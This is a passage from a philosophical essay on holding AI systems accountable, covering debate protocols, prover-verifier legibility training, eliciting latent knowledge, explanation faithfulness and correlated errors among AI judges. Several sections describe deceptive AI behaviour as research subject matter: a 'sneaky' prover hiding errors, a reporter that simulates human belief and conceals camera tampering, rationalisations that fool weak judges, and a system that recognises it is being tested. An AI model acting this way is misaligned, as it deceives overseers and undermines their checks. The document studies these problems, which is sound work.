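Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In prover–estimator debate, Alice (the prover) divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a human to answer. Alice earns points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more if the error is large.

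Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and that neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. For simplicity, suppose also that Alice picks one, bets that 90 percent is too low, and a human checks it immediately. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, so Bob's estimate was 10 points too low and Alice gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Alice can't profit from knowing that there is a flaw, because she doesn't know where it is.

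The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot exploit on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the effort this takes as comparable to hers. That description is generous unless each stage has very few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each stage. For ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion. The theorem gives only an upper limit, however, and training might find a strategy that requires less work.

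The new rules make the debate harder for an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all essential. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99.9 percent probability of being correct, so he is only 0.1 percentage points off on each step but completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't reward Alice in this case without also rewarding a debater who hides a real flaw among 1,000 steps.

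The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in its parts. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice argues from this majority. She loses the majority if ten of the 40 are wrong. If nobody knows which ten, each of the 40 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. With 50 favourable studies out of 99, one wrong study is enough, and *ρ* is 50. For a chain of 1,000 essential steps, *ρ* is 1,000. This kind of debate is therefore poorly suited to long proofs, but a proof assistant handles them easily because it checks every step.

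Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that her argument raises, and the human must be right about the last one. If she can't answer them all or has no stable argument, she may lose even though her conclusion is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable for training a system, but a forum that made decisions this way might reject a sound diagnosis because the argument for it was unstable. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it has needed correction. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an error in their definition of stability affected the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

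*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since simplified the procedure for the same kinds of argument. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to individual errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine. If Alice is lying about the majority of the 60 studies, at least ten of the 40 she relies on must be wrong. Bob therefore catches her at least a quarter of the time by picking one at random, and about 94 percent of the time with ten picks. With this procedure, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does.

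If each study must itself be divided, the probabilities multiply, so after five levels Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim might be only 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but makes no assumptions about. Further progress would require some assumption about how people judge, and no current theory of debate makes one.

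### Rewarding solutions that a weaker system can check

Debate relies on an opponent to find the weak point, but another approach is to make the original solution easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if people or a weaker system can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They train a large language model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether each solution is correct.

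The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution, so it gets practice against well-disguised errors. The prover then trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting all the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejecting every wrong one that a similar prover could produce.

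The training needs problems with known answers because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics. A system that learned to write clear solutions there might also do so for questions that nobody can answer, but it was only rewarded on problems with known answers. The training also uses the small verifier in place of a human reader, who may have different weaknesses.

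The prover trained for legibility also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose first training a solver purely for correctness, then training a second model, the translator, to put its solutions into a form that others can check without changing the answer. However, the translated solution may not preserve how the solver reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues similarly treat legibility as separate from any account of how the model actually reasoned.

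### The diamond in the vault

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer often has only one model to question, with no second model to argue against it. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. The person then has to hope that the model will disclose the relevant information it has.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training may not ensure this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the owner chooses a series whose forecast looks good. Some series are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must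 in some sense register that somebody has tampered with the camera. So the owner trains another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The question is easy to understand, but the owner can't see the answer. Debate wouldn't necessarily help because, as Irving and colleagues remark, debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

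People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened. Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the training cases people believe the truth, so both give the same answers. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Nobody can label those cases correctly, so more training data of the same kind would not separate the two.

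Mistakes in the data make the problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases because the video misled them, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in this kind of training rules out a real system becoming a simulator, though they don't predict that one would.

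Some proposed remedies try to penalise the human simulator for ignoring what happened. It gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe, while the direct translator's answer changes. One could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter can vary its answers at random. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This could work if the model learns that better evaluators reward the truth. But even the best evaluators in training are fallible, and the model might instead learn to answer for an evaluator who is harder to fool but still fallible.

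### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation that satisfies its audience can be one of three kinds. A faithful explanation reports the considerations that produced the output, whether or not they were good. A sound but different justification gives good grounds for the conclusion, but the system reached it another way. A rationalisation gives considerations that did not produce the output and only appear to support it adequately.

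The city's model correctly predicted that the cleaner would keep her flat. Suppose again that loans from relatives had lowered her score. A faithful explanation would mention those loans. A different but sound explanation might be that her landlord has not evicted anyone over arrears this small in twenty years. A rationalisation might cite her steady job, even though most tenants evicted in the city also had steady jobs.

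The fact about her landlord could convince her that the prediction was right. But she might then move to a flat with a stricter landlord and expect to qualify next winter, when the loans would still count against her. She also couldn't object to a criterion she had never heard of. Answerability to her requires faithfully explaining at least the considerations that decided her case.

Mathematicians can be less demanding. If OpenAI's models did produce two different proofs about fluid flow, either one, if valid, would show that the theorem is true, whichever came first. Medicine is somewhere in between. A program could detect tumours from a mark left by one hospital's scanner and still give the sound reasons a radiologist would give for each correct diagnosis. Those reasons would support the diagnoses, but another hospital would need a faithful explanation to know that it shouldn't use the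 program.

None of the methods above directly rewards faithfulness. Debate and legibility training favour arguments that survive checking. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from its own reasoning, because it can't justify its intuitions to the judge. At best, these methods produce sound justifications, but they can produce rationalisations when the judge is too weak. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for defending any answer shows how convincing those rationalisations might be. Eliciting latent knowledge would come closer to faithfulness, since a direct translator reports what the system has registered about the world. But it could report that the diamond is gone without explaining why the system chose the actions that let a thief take it.

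Governments have had the same problem with human officials. Under *Chenery*, a rule of American administrative law, an agency must defend a decision with the reasons in its original record, so its lawyers can't substitute a better one they thought of later. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that such review does constrain agencies, but also encourages them to invest in "review-proof paper trails" instead of better decisions. An AI system trained to win its overseers' approval has a similar incentive.

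The city can run the model again without the loans, a test no court can use on an official. If the cleaner's score then rises above the line, the loans mattered, whatever reason the city gave her. But someone first has to think of removing the loans, out of hundreds of items that may affect one another. An opposing debater with access to the model would have a motive to look for the items that mattered.

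## The view that the people who rely on the system must answer

Even if no test or debate ever produces an explanation the cleaner can follow, she can still ask the city why it let the model decide. The fourth view holds that accountability depends on an answer from the people who built the system, deployed it or acted on its output. They can give reasons for relying on it, such as a track record or an independent check, even when nobody can explain the output itself.

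The model gave the cleaner a low score, and the council chose to use the model. These are separate decisions with separate grounds, and people can follow the council's reasons for relying on the model. A court can ask which tests the council ran, whether the tenants in them resembled the cleaner, and what the council would have done if the results had been worse. Defenders of this view can therefore agree with the pessimist that an account must let the forum judge the reasons, but they think the account has to cover the council's decision rather than the model's.

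### Making oneself answerable

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm for which nobody is morally responsible, because nobody had enough control or foresight. In "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command do. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener returns to his more modest proposal that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for such harm simply by declaring that they are.

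Kiener thinks that whether someone deserves blame does not depend on what they agreed to. If the commander took every reasonable care, blaming her would be wrong whatever she had agreed to, and if she was at fault, she deserves blame without any agreement. But people can take on obligations at will, as they do whenever they make a promise. A promise also gives the other person some control. If a friend has promised to help you move house, he must turn up unless you release him. The philosopher David Owens argues that we have the power to make promises because this kind of control is good for people.

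Kiener thinks injured people have a similar interest. A patient paralysed by a surgical robot could learn what happened from an insurer's report, but she also wants somebody to owe her the explanation, so that she can insist on it or let the matter drop. Whoever accepts this obligation may also have to apologise, find out how she is doing and try to prevent it from happening again. People can accept the obligation before or after the harm, but only if they had some part in developing or using the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the patient, or distract her from the people who should have come forward.

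Nobody has to volunteer, however, so the gap may stay open. Kiener replies that people can have a duty to come forward when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. Institutions could also make answerability a condition of taking certain jobs. He considers this fairer than Champagne and Tonkens's condition because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment. He thinks the strongest objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility. If an engineer wasn't responsible for a death, it is hard to see how later saying she was could make her responsible.

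### Too many people to ask

Kiener's later argument avoids this objection by denying that there was ever a gap. He holds that a person is answerable for harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have done anything wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability.

Kiener's main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgment, says that the driver is not answerable, because the death does not reflect his judgment. Kiener thinks that the parents may demand an answer and that the driver owes them one. The answer can simply be that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Even if the parents already know this, they may need to hear it from him.

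Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not vanish when we fail to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. Once he has hit one, dismissing it as bad luck would show disrespect for the family, so the next best thing includes answering them. The parallel is imperfect, because the father didn't do what he had reason to do, while the driver did everything he was obliged to do. Kiener accepts that he is extending Gardner's idea, and claims only that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes. Someone could agree that the driver owes the parents kindness and the facts, yet deny that this makes him responsible for the death.

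AI systems usually involve more people. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because one person's contribution does not excuse the other. Making only a small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it. Carol would have no such duty only if she had contributed nothing to the crash, for instance if her faulty backup system would have crashed the car but Dan's settings crashed it first.

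A real car also has testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators, and many of them will meet both conditions. Kiener concludes that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people, which is a problem because nobody can question all of them, and picking one would be arbitrary and unjust. This gives his earlier proposal a new use. If Carol is already answerable along with dozens of others, her coming forward gives the victims permission to question her in particular, rather than creating a responsibility she didn't have.

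Both proposals concern harm, so they help the cleaner less than they help the victims of a crash. If the model was right about her and the criteria were fair, turning her down may not have been a harm anyone had to guard against. The city still owes her an answer because it made a decision about her.

### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also conclude that people must answer for what machines tell us, but they start from what it means to assert something. They follow the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom an assertion is an act that commits the speaker. Someone who says that the house is on fire must be ready to defend the claim and to act on it by getting out. A two-year-old who cheerfully announces a fire and makes no move to leave has not understood what he said. Sparrow and Flenady combine this with the common view that machines cannot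 be morally responsible:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot take responsibility for anything.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot assert a claim.

Sparrow and Flenady infer that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, which seems too strong. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things, and he accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. A smoke alarm gives a sleeper an excellent reason to get up, even if she knows of no one who has vouched for it. But Sparrow and Flenady allow such inferences too, and add that whoever draws one is responsible for it. Their argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about who has to answer when an output turns out to be wrong. This claim would hold even if we can sometimes explain a system's outputs by its own reasons,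 as Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, because having reasons is not enough to make a system responsible.

We seldom notice this testimony gap because somebody has usually vouched for the machine already. A doctor who trusts a blood test is also relying on the manufacturer and the regulator. A person who has vouched for a machine is only making an excuse if she answers a challenge with "the machine said so." To justify the claim, she has to say why she considers the machine reliable, though Sparrow and Flenady do not always require her to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform well over time and that her peers respect her judgment.

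The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched in this sense for the code Alpöge released in November 2026 as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge would not stand behind his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out, but the communities could say which checks they had run and why they trusted the result.

Reliability does not settle every question about how people use a system. Suppose the police use one to justify arrests in a minority community they have long treated too harshly. Experts can testify that its predictions are accurate, but Sparrow and Flenady think the wider community must also judge what the police do with them. The wider community can later change its mind, just as courts can overturn earlier decisions.

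### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think that the person who acts on a system's advice often needs to know the system's reasons. They start from the old condition that a responsible agent must know what she is doing. For example, if a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour, she may be responsible for flipping the switch but not for electrocuting him.

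Herbert, a human resources manager, is in a similar position when an accredited hiring system advises him to reject April, a Black woman, because of a bias he doesn't know about. He knows he is rejecting her but can't know he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. He might have become suspicious if he had learned that the system gave special weight to her university, hobbies and postcode.

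They use "responsibility" to mean being open to praise or blame, so they need not disagree with Kiener, who could still expect Herbert to answer April's questions. Their second case is more troublesome for Kiener because it raises doubts about whether Herbert would have anything worthwhile to say.

In this version, Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues argue that his choice will be arbitrary either way. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know whether to follow the system or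 ignore it. They consider a recommendation pointless when Herbert already agrees with it. That slightly overstates the point, since agreement can make him more confident, but the system is most useful when its recommendation differs from his choice.

They think Herbert needs an explanation that lists the considerations the system relied on and the part each played. Suppose April's mother had bribed Yale to admit her. The system may have treated the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as evidence of bad character, or both. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, he can't tell which of these it did, and he may accept one reason and reject the other.

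Now change the case so that Herbert knows the system is far better at this than he is. Say that each judges whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist, that the system is right 95 percent of the time and Herbert 70 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- Only the system is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 percent of all cases.
- Only Herbert is right in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 percent.

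They disagree in 32 percent of cases, and the system is right in about 89 percent of those, so following it is no longer arbitrary. If both were right 80 percent of the time, the system would be right in only half of their disagreements, and the original argument would still hold.

Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes help in this way. But they reply that people and systems often have similar records, and that it can be hard to tell who was right about a job applicant.

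The 89 percent is also an average. Herbert and the system might have disagreed about 320 applicants, with the system right about 285 of them. If 20 of the 320 were Black women, and Herbert was right about 15 of those, the system would have been right in only a quarter of the disagreements most like the one about April. Someone could find this in a more detailed record without any explanation of the system's reasoning, but only if they thought to look at that group.

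If the system's record is also good for applicants like April, Herbert can give her a respectable answer. He can say that he would have shortlisted her, that the system is usually right when they disagree, and that he saw no sign that her case was unusual. This justifies his decision to follow the system but doesn't explain what counted against her. Herbert can therefore sometimes answer for relying on the system without an explanation of its reasons. Such an explanation may still be necessary for blaming him, because if the system did discriminate, he could not have known it from the system's excellent record.

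The same figures make it hard to see what Herbert adds. Unless he has information the system lacks, he is more likely to be wrong than right when he overrules it, so he would do best to approve everything. Sometimes it may be better to leave the human out. Baum and colleagues accept that this may be right for driverless cars that are clearly safer than human drivers and leave no time for explanations, though not for lethal weapons. A company might still keep Herbert so that a person signs the letter.

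### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 was flying from Brazil to France when ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane began to stall. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and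 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, and this plane still had the old ones.

Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but she thinks the rules direct attention to those mistakes and away from others. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. An autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

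Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that running the software disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the story became public.

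Requiring the people who rely on a system to answer for it could easily create more crumple zones. Kiener's idea of making answerability a condition of certain jobs resembles the rule for pilots, and Herbert's employer could write it into his contract. Kiener can reply that owing an answer is different from deserving blame. Herbert's answer might even clear him by showing that he had no information to justify overruling the system. The executives who bought it and the engineers who built it may be answerable as well. But when one person has to answer in public, people may blame him long before they hear from the others, and an executive can usually avoid answering more easily than Herbert can.

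It would be fairer to make people answer only for choices that were really theirs. Herbert chose, at most, whether to overrule the system about April. Somebody else bought it, told him how much weight to give its advice and decided how many applications he should process each day. If he could overrule it only by risking his job, April's demand for reasons should go to whoever created that situation. Sparrow and Flenady likewise warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and could not have vouched for.

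### Responsibility as an empty gesture

Accepting responsibility can also have no consequences for the person who accepts it. A minister who takes full responsibility for a failed system and then carries on as before has given the public very little. If she could never have assessed the system, she may have nothing to tell the public except that she did not understand it.

Kiener replies that answering for harm does not require a detailed explanation of how it came about. The lorry driver can still meaningfully acknowledge his part in the accident, apologise and assure the parents that he took care. This reply works better for accidents than for decisions. The parents want to know whether the driver was careless, and he can tell them, but April wants to know why she didn't get the job, which she can't learn from Herbert's regret.

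Whether vouching is empty depends largely on whether the person would have refused if the evidence had been different. The people who checked Alpöge's code would have rejected it if it had proved something other than the agreed statement, so other mathematicians could learn something from their approval. Tenants learn nothing from the signature of an official who signs every letter the model produces, including the mistaken ones. A hospital could make a doctor's approval of a diagnostic system informative by having her compare its diagnoses with later biopsies and letting her withdraw her approval. She could do this without understanding how the system reached any of the diagnoses.

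Nobody will be able to vouch for some systems, because there is no relevant track record, no way to check the output and no explanation that anyone can follow. A person who accepts responsibility for such a system can promise to compensate those it harms, but she cannot justify having relied on it. A court or regulator can still ask her why she relied on it, and it does not need to understand the system to see that she has no good answer.

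## Must whoever calls an agent to account be able to assess its reasons?

The four views differ first on what a forum must be able to do. Pessimists say it must be able to judge the reasons for a decision, while on the other views it can judge those reasons with help or judge something else.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "assess". When a hospital board investigates a death, it can assess the surgeon's grounds by asking whether the bleeding called for a second operation. It can assess her process by finding out whether she looked at the scan, consulted a colleague and followed the hospital's rules. It can also assess her conduct under questioning, such as whether she answers what the board asked and admits what she didn't know. A surgeon can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, for example by following a careful process and still making a bad decision.

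### What juries, courts and patients assess

A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed usually can't check either one's calculations. American judges therefore screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. Under a rule from a 1923 case about an early lie detector, the method behind the testimony had to be generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether it has passed peer review and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive, and the Court told judges to focus on the method rather than the conclusion. In *Experts*, a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) points out that both tests make the judge rely on the opinions of other experts.

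Courts that review government agencies also concentrate on process. In a 1913 case about railway rates, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a federal commission's technical conclusions, but could check that it had enough evidence and had followed fair procedures. During a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens expressed the attitude more bluntly, saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Nicholas Caputo recounts this history in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* and concludes that courts could make agencies give reasons but could not ensure the reasons were good. The procedures have also become a burden. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments.

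A patient deciding whether to have an operation can assess even less of the medical reasoning. She can ask how many of these operations the surgeon has done, what would happen if she waited, and whether another surgeon would give the same advice. But she is the best judge of some of the reasons for or against it, such as how much singing matters to her if the operation might damage her voice.

Juries, courts and patients may not hold experts to account well. But if holding an expert to account requires assessing all of the expert's reasons for oneself, most of them have never done it.

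### Reasons to believe that someone else has reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that this kind of reliance is rational. His layman believes a claim because he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman hasn't done the research, may lack the talent to learn how, couldn't judge the evidence, and may not even understand it. If his belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, since each would have to take a larger share of that knowledge on trust.

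Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who sorted through more than two million photographs to find 47 events. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

This limits what a layman can achieve by asking questions. He may raise a decisive objection, but only the expert and the expert's colleagues can tell whether it is decisive. If they dismiss it, he may have to accept that it was a bad objection, even though it still seems good to him. He can still sometimes judge whether the expert has something to gain, refuses to admit mistakes or is covering for colleagues.

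Hardwig also claims that the layman's reasons are not evidence for what he believes. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* replies that they are. This seems right, because learning that a good cardiologist recommends a drug should make a patient more confident that it works. But she still has only a reason to rely on the cardiologist and lacks the cardiologist's grounds for recommending the drug.

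Hardwig requires a chain of people relying on one another to end with someone who has the evidence, and this condition is more important for AI. In his examples, that someone is always a human. If only an AI system could follow the grounds for a conclusion, every human would be a layman, unable to tell whether an objection to the conclusion was any good.

### Choosing between experts that are copies

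Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and wants to know which to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including their qualifications;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. their track records.

Suppose the experts are AI systems that disagree about whether a dam is safe, and that they are copies of one model or closely related models. Copies can disagree because a language model's output is partly random and because their users may have given them different information.

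The novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments directly, since she can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is a poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right, so the novice can learn almost nothing from their manner. An unanswered objection can still be informative, as in a debate between AI systems, but if both systems have the same blind spot, neither will raise the objection that would expose it.

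The novice can also put the same question to a hundred fresh copies of the AI, changing an irrelevant detail each time, which no court can do with a human witness. If the answer changes, she has good reason to doubt all of the copies, but a consistent answer may still be a mistake they all share.

Agreement is the evidence that suffers most. Suppose expert *X* asserts a hypothesis *H*. The novice should multiply her odds on *H* by the number of times likelier *X* was to assert it if true than if false. If a second expert, *Y*, then asserts *H* too, she should multiply again by

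P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, *H* true) / P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, *H* false)

If *X* would assert *H* 90 percent of the time if *H* were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false, the first ratio is 9, and a novice who began at 50 percent should move to 90. If *Y* is equally good and fully independent, the second ratio is also 9, and she should move to almost 99 percent. Goldman compares this with a guru's follower, who agrees with the guru whether or not *H* is true. The second ratio is then 1, so the novice should stay at 90. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with *X* only 80 percent of the time, if he does so equally often when *X* is right and when *X* is wrong.

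Different AI models usually fall somewhere between a follower and an independent expert. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. They compared the judges' decisions with trusted labels and measured *ρ*, the average correlation between the judges' errors. By a standard approximation, *n* judges provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The researchers made ten judges from five small models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as only about 1.4.

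If two judges are each right 92 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong in about 5 percent of the cases where they agree, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors were independent. A single judge is wrong 8 percent of the time, so the second opinion still helps, but much less than it appears to.

The figure of 0.56 may be somewhat too high, because when a label is wrong, three judges who are all right count as having made the same mistake. This matters most for judges who make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to a tenth of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but they report this test only for the ten weaker judges. Other research is consistent with their main result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models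 and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found correlated errors there too, although its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

Third-party appraisals are only as independent as the appraisers. Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the institutions accept. When one model grades a closely related model, the grade may likewise show only that the two accept the same methods and facts. A laboratory can get better evidence by testing the model on problems with known answers, but the result is a track record rather than an appraisal.

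Evidence of bias can still give a forum reason to be wary of an AI model that defends its owner's products. Goldman cites a comparable case, a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But such evidence can't help the forum choose between two copies of a model, which have the same owner and the same training. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and a novice consulting copies of a biased model would be in that position.

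The best evidence still available to a novice is a track record. Goldman explains that a question only experts can answer today may become one that anybody can answer later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street will know. A novice can therefore recognise expertise without acquiring it. Identical copies of a model have an advantage over human experts, because one copy's record on a type of case applies to all of them, whereas a surgeon's trainee may be less skilled than her teacher. But two copies that disagree about the dam have the same record, so it gives the novice no reason to prefer either. The novice can use the record only to decide how far to trust the model, and even then new cases may differ from past ones, or the system may have recognised that it was being tested.

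### Opaque officials

Caputo argues that human officials are opaque too. When a claims examiner turns down an application for disability benefits, nobody can verify that the reasons she writes down are the ones that led to her decision. She may not know herself, because psychologists have found that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgments. The law relies on proxies instead, requiring officials to keep a record, give reasons and respond to objections, and reviewers then examine the documents. This holds officials to account for what they say they did, which may not be what they did.

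AI reasoning may become easier to inspect than a human examiner's. Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a network represent, might one day show that a system really did consider an objection from a member of the public, or that its stated reasons were a pretext. Nobody can inspect an examiner's thinking this way. AI auditors could also examine every decision, while human reviewers have time only for a sample. Caputo thinks such methods could eventually let the law rely less on procedure, but only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. He treats this as a claim that experience could refute, and says his proposal fails if the cost of audits keeps pace with complexity.

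He also grants that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. Even if these techniques improve, he expects courts to check that specialists have done a proper analysis, much as they now check that an agency has done its scientific work. Courts would still be reviewing a process, though one closer to the actual reasoning.

Inspection would also show what a system had considered, but not whether those considerations were good grounds. Knowing what was considered may be nearly enough for the examiner's decisions, because the law specifies which facts about a claimant count. It would help much less with a new theory of how a dam fails, because nobody has a list of the right considerations to compare it with. Caputo has therefore shown that it would be unfair to reject AI for a kind of opacity we accept in officials, but not that proxies will work as well for a system that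 can outthink everyone who reviews it.

### Experts of equal ability

A pessimist can say that proxies work for human experts because other people can still judge the substance. When an agency limits a pollutant, companies and campaigners can hire scientists as good as the agency's to look for mistakes. A judge reviewing the limit can then ask whether the agency had a reply to the mistakes they found, without having to find them herself. Similarly, the board that reviews a surgeon includes other surgeons, and legislators who question a central bank have economists on their staff. Hardwig also relies on scrutiny by peers when he says that bias matters less among them, because they "will be found out". If an AI system surpassed every human expert, its only peers would be other AI systems, and the evidence so far suggests that AI systems make many of the same mistakes as each other.

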